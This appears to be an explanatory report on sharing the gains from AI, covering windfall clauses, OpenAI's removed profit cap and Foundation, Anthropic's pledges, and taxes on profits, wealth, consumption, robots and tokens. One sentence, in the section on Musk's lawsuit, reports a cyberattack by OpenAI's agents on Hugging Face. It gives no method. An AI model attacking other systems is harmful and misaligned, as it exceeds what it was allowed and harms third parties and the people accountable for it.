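- **Measure:** The after-tax income of the median household, and the average after-tax income of the poorest fifth, will each grow by at least the same percentage as national income per household, all adjusted for inflation.
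- **Baseline:** Incomes in 2025, calculated with that year's methods.
- **Date:** Incomes in 2030, which the statistics office will publish by 30 September 2031.
- **Auditor:** The national audit office, which will certify the result within 60 days.
- **Consequence:** For every full five percentage points by which the slower of the two incomes falls short, the treasury will pay out 1% of national income a year for five years, in equal amounts to every household.

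In this version, shared prosperity means that gaps should not widen, with extra protection for the poorest. Using two incomes makes it harder to help the middle at the expense of the bottom. National income includes the profits that companies keep, so shareholders could not hide gains by leaving them in the company. The pledge covers all growth, so nobody has to work out which part came from AI.

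In the five-household economy, income per household grew by 30% and the two protected incomes by 2%. The shortfall of 28 points contains five full steps, so the treasury would pay out 5% of $650,000, which is $32,500, or $6,500 per household. The poorest household would then have $26,900, slightly more than if its income had grown by 30%. The middle household would have $57,500, well short of the $65,000 it would have had with 30% growth. If the richest household funded all the payments, its net cost would be $26,000, or about 18% of its gain.

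A government could meet this pledge during a slump that hit the rich hardest, so it might add a minimum growth rate for the incomes of the poorest fifth. A later parliament could also repeal the pledge, but it would have to do so openly. No company could make this pledge, because no company controls a country's taxes or wages. A company would have to base its own pledge on something in its accounts, such as profits or shares.

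## Can an AI company bind itself to share its profits?

An AI company can legally bind itself to share its profits by signing a contract with an organisation that will receive the money. The most developed design for such a contract is the windfall clause, in which a company commits in advance to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They had in mind profits larger than any company has ever earned, which they considered unlikely but possible if AI came to do most human work.

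### What a company would owe

The clause compares a company's yearly profit before tax with world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because a fixed dollar threshold would lose its meaning if AI made the economy several times larger. As with income tax, the rate rises in brackets, and each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The table applies the paper's illustrative rates to two levels of profit, assuming world output is a round $100 trillion.

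| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Owed on a profit of $500 billion | Owed on a profit of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% (the first $100 billion) | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% (up to $1 trillion) | 1% | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% (up to $10 trillion) | 20% | $0 | $400 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $4 billion (0.8% of profit) | $409 billion (13.6% of profit) |

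Nvidia's pre-tax profit of $84 billion in the year to January 2025 would have been too small to trigger any payment. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1% of world output, and they found no company in history that had reached 1%.

The brackets apply to each company separately, so the amount owed under the clause depends more on how concentrated profits are than on the total gains from AI. A single company with a profit of $5 trillion would owe $809 billion. Ten companies that earned $500 billion each would owe a total of $40 billion on the same combined profit.

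Charging each rate only on the profit within its bracket avoids a sudden jump in what the company owes. If a company owed 20% of its whole profit as soon as it reached $1 trillion, the last dollar would cost it $200 billion, and it would have a strong reason to keep its profit just below that level. The 1% bracket is meant to produce small early payments, which would get both sides used to the arrangement and be evidence in court that the company had meant to be bound.

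### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a $409 billion gift would not breach directors' duty to act in their company's interests. Courts there follow the business judgment rule, which gives directors wide freedom to decide what is good for the company, including whether to make gifts that win it goodwill. The gifts must also be reasonable, and judges have used the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In one case the court accepted a museum gift worth between 7% and 17% of the company's net income, depending on who valued it.

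A payment of 13.6% might pass that test anyway, but the paper mainly argues that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors sign, as it does with share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth around $100 million. They brought in more than $5.3 billion when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, but nobody concludes from this that the original award was improper.

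The paper estimates the expected cost for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Given the higher world output forecast for that year, the company would owe $488 billion annually. The paper takes 10% off for each year of delay and multiplies by the 1% chance, which puts the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million in 2010 dollars. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead, gave roughly $414 million in the same dollars. The more usual discounting method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion, which is still conceivable for a large company.

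This argument gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. With a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, or 500 times Gilead's donations. A board would find that much harder to defend as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, because companies would be most willing to sign while they thought they would never have to pay.

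A shareholder could also wait until the payments came due and ask a court to block them. The shareholder would have to win the underlying case, prove irreparable harm and persuade the judge that fairness favoured stopping the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think such a challenge would probably fail in Delaware, and they found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate donation. But no court has ruled on a contract like this one, and they accept that judges might depart from precedent for something so new.

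### Who would collect the money

The other party to the contract would be a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public. If the distributor promised something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's generosity, the clause would be an ordinary contract and the distributor could sue for the money. A court might enforce even a one-sided promise under promissory estoppel, which protects people who reasonably relied on someone's word. American courts are especially willing to enforce promises made to charities. Courts in some states, including California and New York, still require that the charity acted on the promise, but creating an organisation to handle the windfall would probably be enough.

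Winning in court would be harder when the debtor is one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They admit that a contract can't remove the risk of the company bribing or threatening judges and lawmakers, and neither measure would help much if the company could do that.

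### Ways to avoid paying, and reasons not to sign

The most obvious way to evade the clause is to move profits to a company that has not signed it. The clause could prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. Selling the technology to an outside firm at full value would not help the shareholders either, because the sale price would count as profit. This safeguard is weaker if the same people own both companies and agree on a low price, though a court might treat such a deal as fraud.

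Reinvestment is harder to deal with. Suppose the company in the last column of the table spends another $2.5 trillion on research, which it can deduct from profit straight away. Its profit falls to $500 billion and its payment falls from $409 billion to $4 billion, while the research may make its shares more valuable. Since the company always keeps at least half of any extra profit, it has no reason to waste money to avoid the clause. But AI developers want to spend heavily on research anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the company's stock market value instead, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders, but a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

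A company that signs might also fall behind a less public-spirited competitor that doesn't, because investors choosing between two equally promising developers would prefer the one that had not promised away part of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the distributor in shares and selling new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. That would protect new investors, but partly at the expense of the people the clause is meant to benefit. They concede that if bad incentives turn out to be unavoidable, the clause may not be worth pursuing.

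The handicap disappears if every competitor signs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which all the companies have promised part of the prize, so each competes for a smaller one and should be less willing to take dangerous shortcuts. In the model, the sacrifice depends partly on how closely the causes match the company's values, so companies would be more willing to sign if they could choose the causes.

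American courts have let managers direct company gifts to their favourite charities, which worries people who object to donors deciding what the public needs. O'Keefe and colleagues want everyone to have some say, perhaps by electing the people who distribute the money or by giving individuals the right to challenge them in court. They also suggest giving companies some influence so that they will sign. These aims conflict, and the paper doesn't choose between them. Recipients may also refuse the money. In 1946 a Belgian mining company that had profited hugely from uranium for the atomic bomb offered the colonial government of the Congo a cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the company's profits.

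Other critics doubt the whole approach. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, argues in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that sharing profits after they are made may not be enough.

### Charging less instead of giving more

A developer could also share the gains without collecting them as profit. In *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, Korinek and Schnidman find that a developer can do more good by lowering its prices than by extracting large profits, and can direct more of the benefit to people in need by charging them less than others.

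Adding a third customer to the translation example shows why. A translation still costs $10 to produce. The law firm would pay up to $100 for one, the family up to $40, and a student in a poor country up to $15.

| Prices | Who buys | Buyers' gain | Profit to give away | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | Law firm | $1 | $89 | $90 |
| $10 for everyone | All three | $125 | $0 | $125 |
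| $70, $20 and $5 | All three | $60 | $65 | $125 |

The first developer could give away all its profit and still do less good than the second, because the family and the student never got their translations. But when everyone pays $10, most of the gain goes to the law firm. In the last row, the law firm pays more, the student pays less than the translation costs to produce, and the developer still has $65 for research or gifts.

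In practice, a developer needs to stop the law firm from buying at the student's price and to recover the cost of building the system, which the example leaves out. A low price doesn't help a translator who has lost all their income, so it can't replace payments to people. Korinek and Schnidman also report findings that complicate the case for simply making AI cheap. They conclude that using the technology for research and investment before consumption would increase growth and welfare, and that competitive markets would provide too little safety.

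Their result gives some support to Altman's view that OpenAI shares prosperity by making AI widely available. But a promise to keep prices low is hard to verify, because outsiders would need to know a developer's costs and what it could have charged to tell whether it was sharing anything.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's capped-profit structure was the nearest thing to a windfall clause at a leading developer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and found it needed billions of dollars for computing power. It therefore created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors and employees could earn from it (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

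The promise had a formula and a recipient, which most of the charters lack. But OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor, and it warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects press reports from 2023 that OpenAI planned to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, a plan the company had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 600-fold after ten years.

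By the end of 2024, OpenAI wanted to drop the arrangement. It needed still more capital, and its *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* explained that investors putting in such large sums "need conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares. The cap would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. They may have objected to its complexity, or they may have thought such profits were a real possibility.

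OpenAI removed the caps in its recapitalisation of 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The value of these shares now rises and falls with that of other shareholders' shares.

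#### What the nonprofit gave up

The Foundation gained in ordinary outcomes but lost in extreme ones. If, for example, investors had put in $10 billion, all with a 100-fold cap, they would have received the first $1 trillion the company paid out, and the nonprofit would have received the rest.

| Total paid out to owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
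| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The real caps varied, and the two deals could be equal at a total much higher or lower than $1.35 trillion. Either way, the cap would have done the most for the public in the future that OpenAI's Charter was about, when machines outperform people at most economically valuable work.

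The Foundation has some protection in that future because it also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares this would bring, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the loss it would make up.

#### How much has reached the public

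In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment, split between health research and technical protection against AI's risks. This spending may be very useful, but it doesn't give people an income.

The money will take time to arrive because most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares rather than cash, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* notes. A funding round in early 2026 raised the value of the stake to over $180 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that the Foundation planned to spend $1 billion that year. That is about 0.6% of the stake, or 12 cents for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Selling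 the entire stake at that value would raise about $22 per person.

### The attorneys general and their conditions

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries and can go to court on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI's Charter named nobody who could go to court for them. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Both attorneys general reviewed the recapitalisation for about a year and agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

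Most of the conditions are about control and safety. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) adds ways to monitor the company. The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. The San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

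The memorandum does not require the Foundation to give away any particular amount, or to spend anything on people who lose work to AI. The attorney general could go to court if the annual report never appeared, but would have a much harder case if the report showed very small grants.

Critics also doubted that the Foundation would stand up to the company. All but one of the Foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too, and the conditions required only one more to leave the company's board within a year. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to a fully independent charity. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit company in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion of stock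 to two foundations. An independent foundation could have bargained harder over the caps, though it might have lost the power to appoint OpenAI's directors.

### The lawsuit that ran out of time

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. He wanted them to pay damages to OpenAI's charitable arm and wanted Altman removed from the board. After a three-week trial, a jury deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

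The jury found only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes from the case that private individuals are a poor means of enforcing a nonprofit's obligations. Musk had more money than any other possible plaintiff and was there when OpenAI made its founding promises, but he still did not get a ruling on them.

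States have more power to sue. In November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the company over the July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The case is about safety, and those laws would be of little use against a company that kept its systems secure but didn't share its profits.

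### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic has never had a profit cap. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit now is. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The law does not set how much weight each should get, so a board could give away half the profit or none of it and claim to have balanced them.

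Anthropic and its founders have added promises that involve larger sums. The seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth resembles the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half of their fortunes but sign nothing enforceable. Founders who want to be bound can instead join the Founders Pledge, which O'Keefe and colleagues describe as a binding commitment by technology entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares.

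In June 2026, Anthropic set aside $200 million for trials and evaluations of economic policies, and $150 million for fellowships that help people early in their careers bring AI's benefits to American communities. The $350 million total is about 0.035% of the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The research may well affect how governments share much larger sums, but the programmes are not a share of the company's gains, since their funding would stay the same if profits grew a hundredfold. Anthropic has also offered to help pay for government responses, and that contribution could grow with the need, but the company has not specified an amount.

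### Which promises an outsider could enforce

The amount promised turns out to be a poor guide to how binding a promise is.

| Commitment | What it fixes | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|
| A signed windfall clause | A share of profit | The distributor, and anyone else the contract allows |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025 | All returns above the caps | The nonprofit, or an attorney general protecting its assets |
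| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | 26% of the company in October 2025, with no minimum for grants | An attorney general, if the Foundation misuses them |
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | Control, notice and reports | California's attorney general |
| Public benefit status (both companies) | A duty to balance interests | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of their wealth | Probably nobody, unless a founder signs a contract with a charity |
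| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve | Probably nobody outside the company, which would own the fund |
| Anthropic's $350 million | A fixed sum | Probably nobody, until recipients have signed agreements |

Outsiders can more easily gain the right to sue over how a company with public benefit status balances interests once its shares trade on a stock exchange. While the company is private, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares between them to sue, which would cost $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. After it lists, a stake worth $2 million is enough. A campaign group could buy that, but it would still have to persuade a court that the directors had exceeded their wide discretion.

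The attorneys general of Delaware and California come closest to representing everyone else. Voters in those states elect them, but most of the people OpenAI has promised to benefit live in other countries and can't vote for either.

Even an enforceable promise lasts only as long as the people who can enforce it want to keep it. OpenAI was able to remove its profit cap without breaking it because the investors gained from the removal, the nonprofit's board agreed, and the attorneys general chose not to object. A windfall clause would have the same weakness if the company could choose the distributor's directors. It would be much harder to undo if the contract named several independent distributors in different countries and required all of them to consent to any change.

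## Which taxes could reach the gains from AI?

Governments in rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing work, so a fall in labour's share of income would cost them money. Suppose a country with an income of $100 billion taxes labour at 30% and capital at 15%. When labour's share is 60%, it collects $18 billion from workers and $6 billion from owners, or 24% of income. If labour's share drops to 30%, it collects $9 billion from workers and $10.5 billion from owners, or 19.5%.

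Raising the capital rate to about 21% would fill the gap if owners did not move their income abroad or invest less. Growth of about 23% in total income would also fill it, because the old rates would again bring in $24 billion. But workers' income would still have fallen from $60 billion to about $37 billion, so more people would need help from the same budget.

As labour's share of output falls, taxing the remaining wages more heavily would eventually fail to make up the lost revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate that a labour tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is labour's share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. Raising 26% would take a tax rate of 87%.

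### Corporate profit

A tax on company profit seems the most direct way to reach AI's gains, but its effect on investment depends on which part of the profit it takes. The normal return is the minimum investors need to put their money in, and any profit above it is economic rent. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but a tax on rent alone doesn't, because the investment is still worth making.

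A government can tax mainly rent by letting companies deduct the whole cost of an investment at once. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre and the tax rate is 25%. The deduction saves it $25 million in tax, so its own outlay is $75 million. If the data centre brings in $108 million a year later, the company pays $27 million in tax and keeps $81 million, an 8% return on its outlay, which is the same as without the tax. If the data centre brings in $150 million, the company keeps $112.5 million and the government gets $37.5 million. In effect, the government pays a quarter of the cost and takes a quarter of the proceeds.

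Korinek and Lockwood point out that existing corporate taxes already come close to this, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest. When the deductions are generous, a company that borrows to invest may receive a subsidy. A US law of July 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. An AI developer that keeps expanding may therefore owe little tax for years.

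Rent is also hard to recognise. Suppose ten start-ups each spend $1 billion on AI, nine fail and the tenth earns back $11 billion. The winner's $10 billion profit looks like rent, but the ten together earned a return of only 10%. If the government takes half of the winner's profit and gives the losers nothing, the group gets back $6 billion of the $10 billion it put in, and fewer investors will try next time. A tax on rent needs to compensate losses at the same rate as it taxes gains, which governments rarely do.

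Shareholders bear most of a corporate tax. If the tax reduces investment, workers bear some of it too, through lower wages. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that owners of capital bear three-quarters and workers a quarter. The workers' share would presumably shrink if machines no longer made workers more productive.

### Profits that cross borders

Companies can also avoid the tax by reporting their profit in another country, which is easy for AI developers because nobody can say exactly what the rights to a model are worth. Suppose a developer makes $8 billion in profit from customers in a country with a 25% tax, where it would owe $2 billion. It pays a $7 billion licence fee to its own subsidiary in a tax haven, which owns the rights to the model and pays tax at 5%. The developer then owes $250 million in its customers' country and the subsidiary owes $350 million in the haven,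 for a total of $600 million.

The global minimum tax limits this saving. Since 2024, dozens of countries have applied a minimum rate of 15% to multinational groups with yearly revenue of €750 million or more. If a group pays less than that in one country, that country has the first right to collect the difference, followed by the parent company's country and then other countries where the group operates. In the example, the minimum tax adds $700 million, raising the total to $1.3 billion. That is still well short of $2 billion, and the customers' country gets none of the extra money.

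The minimum tax has two weaknesses that matter for AI. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed that only the low-tax country itself could collect the tax from groups with American parents, because the United States has minimum taxes of its own. Most leading AI companies are American. The rules also exempt an annual return on buildings and equipment, which will eventually be 5% of the assets' value. At that rate, a group with $50 billion of data centres in a low-tax country could earn $2.5 billion there each year outside the minimum tax.

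Some countries tax sales to their own residents instead. Britain takes 2% of large companies' revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. AI developers would find it hard to avoid a similar tax on their services by moving a subsidiary, and would owe it even if they made a loss. But customers would probably pay much of it through higher prices, and other governments may retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

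### Capital gains and wealth

Much of the gain from AI so far has come as higher share prices, which a corporate tax can't reach until the expected profits arrive. A capital gains tax can, but usually only when the owner sells. A founder whose shares rise from almost nothing to $10 billion owes no US tax on that gain while holding them, and can borrow against them to cover living expenses. If the founder dies without selling, the heirs never owe income tax on the gain.

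A higher capital gains tax rate gives owners another reason not to sell. Taxing gains at death, or every year for shares that trade on an exchange, would reduce that incentive. The tax falls on shareholders, though in the United States pension funds, charities and most foreign investors don't pay it. It may also discourage people from founding companies, but raising the rate can't discourage investments that have already produced gains.

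Owners owe a yearly wealth tax even if they sell nothing. At 2%, the founder would owe $200 million a year. But a wealth tax is a poor way to target rent, because it takes a larger share of the income from ordinary investments than from highly profitable ones. A 2% tax takes 40% of the income from an asset that returns 5% a year, but only 5% of the income from one that returns 40%.

Owners can avoid a wealth tax by moving abroad or by understating the value of a private company. Partly for such reasons, the number of OECD countries with a broad wealth tax fell from 12 in 1990 to four in 2017. A founder without cash might also have to sell shares each year to pay the tax. Accepting shares as payment, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed for a tax on AI companies, would solve that problem.

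### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while AI is displacing labour but people still do most of the consuming. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on both, because someone who spends $100 gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax.

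This tax doesn't discourage saving. Someone who saves that $100 at 10% has $110 a year later, which buys $88 of goods, 10% more than the original $80. A 50% tax on investment income would have left $105, so waiting would have earned only 5%.

Consumption taxes tend to take a larger share of poor people's income, because they spend more of it. Returning the money in equal payments reverses this. If one household buys $20,000 of goods and another buys $400,000, a 25% tax takes $5,000 from the first and $100,000 from the second. Splitting the revenue equally gives each household $52,500, which leaves the poorer one $47,500 better off. But the rates could become high. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that to replace all existing US taxes, which take about 25% of GDP, the government would need to add about 37.5% to the price of everything people buy.

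People can avoid a consumption tax by buying from sellers who evade it, spending their money abroad, or doing things for themselves. For example, the tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments may need different rates for different goods to offset such effects. A sudden increase in the tax would also hit retired people who had already paid income tax on their savings.

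The greatest difficulty with a sales tax is that the main owners of AI may spend very little of what they earn. In theory this only delays the tax, since a fortune left to grow will later be spent on more taxed goods. But if heirs keep reinvesting it, the delay could last for generations. Owners of large fortunes can also use them to gain political influence without buying anything the tax covers.

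### Should governments tax capital in the long run?

In the mid-1980s the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd each concluded that the best long-run tax on capital income is zero. Their main concern was that the tax compounds. If $1 earns 10% a year for 30 years, it grows to $17.45. If the government takes 30% of the return every year, it grows to only $7.61. The tax reduces what a saver can spend next year by less than 3%, but it reduces what they can spend in 30 years by 56%.

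Korinek and Lockwood get a similar result in their model, where a government can always replace a tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax in a way that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. But this requires that people can borrow freely and that the differences in their earning power stay the same for life, and neither assumption fits well for a translator who is about to lose work to AI.

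Other economists dispute the zero-tax result even for an economy without AI. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommended in 2011 that governments tax capital income. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning later showed that the best long-run tax can be positive in Judd's own model if people's saving responds weakly enough to future returns. Korinek and Lockwood also favour some tax on capital if evasion or administrative costs limit the consumption tax. They reason that introducing a small capital tax redistributes a good deal and hardly affects saving.

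Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes for a later stage, in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax capital directly. The same would be true if AI belonged to a few people who already had everything they wanted. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%.

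If the capital were worth $100 trillion and grew by 20% a year before tax, a 4% tax would give people $4.8 trillion in the first year, and the capital would still grow by about 15%. If people were less willing to wait, the best rate could be about 11%. That would give them $13.2 trillion in the first year, but the capital would grow by only about 7%, so the 4% tax would pay more each year from the fifteenth year on. Both calculations assume that a government could still collect taxes from whoever or whatever owned nearly everything.

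### Land and electricity

Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it in response to a tax, so a land tax falls on the owners and doesn't reduce investment. Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can replicate. But assessors find it hard to separate a site's value from the value of the buildings on it.

These resources also generate too little income today to replace taxes on labour. Natural resources account for roughly 5% of world income, so taxing away all of it would barely fill the 4.5% gap in the opening example. That share might rise if AI made land and energy scarcer.

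Electricity is easier to tax because it is already metered. But a tax on all electricity would fall on households as well as AI companies, and a tax only on data centres would raise modest sums. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2024 would have brought in about $21 billion worldwide. Companies could respond by using more efficient chips, which would be useful, or by building in countries without the tax.

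### Robots

Bill Gates argued in 2017 that governments should tax robots to replace the revenue they lose when people lose their jobs. Economists usually object to taxing machines that businesses use in production. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in a classic theorem that a government with enough other taxes should not tax such inputs, because doing so reduces what the economy can produce. The government can tax incomes or spending instead.

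*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) gives a different reason from Gates's for making an exception. In its model, automation raises total tax revenue, so the government has no lost revenue to replace. The model's "robots" include any equipment or software that replaces people in routine jobs and makes people in other jobs more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do.

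Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and work 40 hours a week, for $800. If the government offers generous support to people who earn $800 a week, someone who can earn $80 an hour could qualify by working only 10 hours. This limits how generous the government can be. A robot tax raises demand for routine workers and narrows the pay gap. If the wages become $22 and $75, the better-paid worker needs almost 12 hours to match a routine worker's full-time pay. Cutting hours to qualify is then less attractive, so the government can offer more support.

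Rebelo and colleagues calculated that the best robot tax would be 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third, and zero after that. By then, the workers who chose routine jobs before automation will have retired, and younger people can choose other work. A government would have to commit to this decline in advance, since in every decade it would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of the time.

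The economists Costinot and Werning found a similarly small tax by a different method. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, they derived formulas that use evidence on how robots affect pay across the income scale. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports their estimate for the United States as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

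Both findings concern robots that replace only some workers. The zero tax in the long run depends on young people having better jobs to move into, an assumption that transformative AI would undermine. But if machines could do every job, a robot tax could no longer protect routine workers' pay and would simply be a tax on capital.

Defining a robot is also difficult. A law could cover a mechanical arm but miss the accounting software that replaces a clerk, and companies would have good reason to design machines that fall outside the definition. Companies that use robots would pay the tax at first but would probably pass some of it on to customers through higher prices.

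### Chips and tokens

Who bears a tax on computing power depends on how scarce chips are. In the earlier example, a chipmaker without competitors sells chips for $30,000 that it would still produce at $10,000. If buyers will pay no more than $30,000 and the chipmaker can't make more chips, a $3,000 tax comes out of its rent and the number of chips sold doesn't change. If competition had pushed the price down to $10,000, buyers would have to pay $13,000 and would buy fewer chips. The same tax could therefore be nearly harmless during a shortage and slow investment afterwards.

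A developer could avoid the tax by renting computing power in another country. *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project that Growiec and colleagues review, proposes that countries cap the total production of chips and robots, auction permits before any are built, and let companies trade the permits. Evasion would be harder because the state would collect the money before the machines exist, but countries would have to agree on the cap.

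A token tax would apply to the text, images or other output that AI systems generate. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only to final customers. A family would pay it to have a letter translated, but a law firm translating contracts would not. They prefer it to a tax on chips because it doesn't raise the cost of using AI in production. Customers would bear most of the tax, and some might avoid it by running free models on their own computers.

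The tax would have to be a percentage of the price. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would have been 5% of the price of a GPT-3.5-level model in late 2022, but 14 times the price two years later.

The table compares the two broadest assessments of these taxes. For Growiec and colleagues, it shows each tax's long-run effect on income inequality if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. They reach the same conclusions whether AI automates some or all essential tasks.

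| Tax | Effect on inequality, Growiec and colleagues | Role while people do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood | Role once AI systems absorb most resources, Korinek and Lockwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, including chips and robots | Reduces it | Secondary | Main source of revenue |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Reduces it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Land and energy | Reduces it, less reliably | Increasingly valuable for land | Still valuable for land |
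| Consumption | Reduces it, but less than a capital tax | Main source of revenue | Not enough |
| Tokens | No lasting effect | Useful if only final customers pay | None proposed |

The two papers rank capital and consumption taxes differently because they address different questions. Growiec and colleagues look for the tax that takes most from the most unequally owned source of income. Their framework leaves out how people respond to taxes, so it doesn't count any investment lost to a high capital tax. Korinek and Lockwood focus on that loss. Growiec and colleagues do warn that owners may move capital abroad or lobby to keep the payments from growing, and they expect tax havens to defeat capital taxes unless countries cooperate.

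They rate token taxes poorly in the long run because they forecast that AI software will end up earning almost nothing. They think the tax could reduce inequality considerably in the short run, while a few companies own the leading models. Even in the long run, a real token tax may work better than they expect. The price of AI covers chips and electricity as well as software, so a percentage tax on that price would still reach some of the income from hardware.

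### Why a profit tax may fall short

Even a perfect tax on rent might not raise enough to compensate the people AI harms. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach this conclusion in a model that divides workers into three groups by their relation to AI:

- **Substitutable workers** do tasks that AI can also do, such as translation, routine coding and customer service.
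- **Complementary workers**, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI and are also useful elsewhere in the economy.
- **Final-goods workers**, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

In this model, people have to make AI, so it doesn't come from a stock of capital. Once AI is productive enough to compete with substitutable workers, employers can choose between the two, so those workers can't earn more than the AI costs. Their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Complementary workers' pay rises faster than the economy grows, because AI companies and other employers compete for them. Final-goods workers' pay grows at the same rate as the economy.

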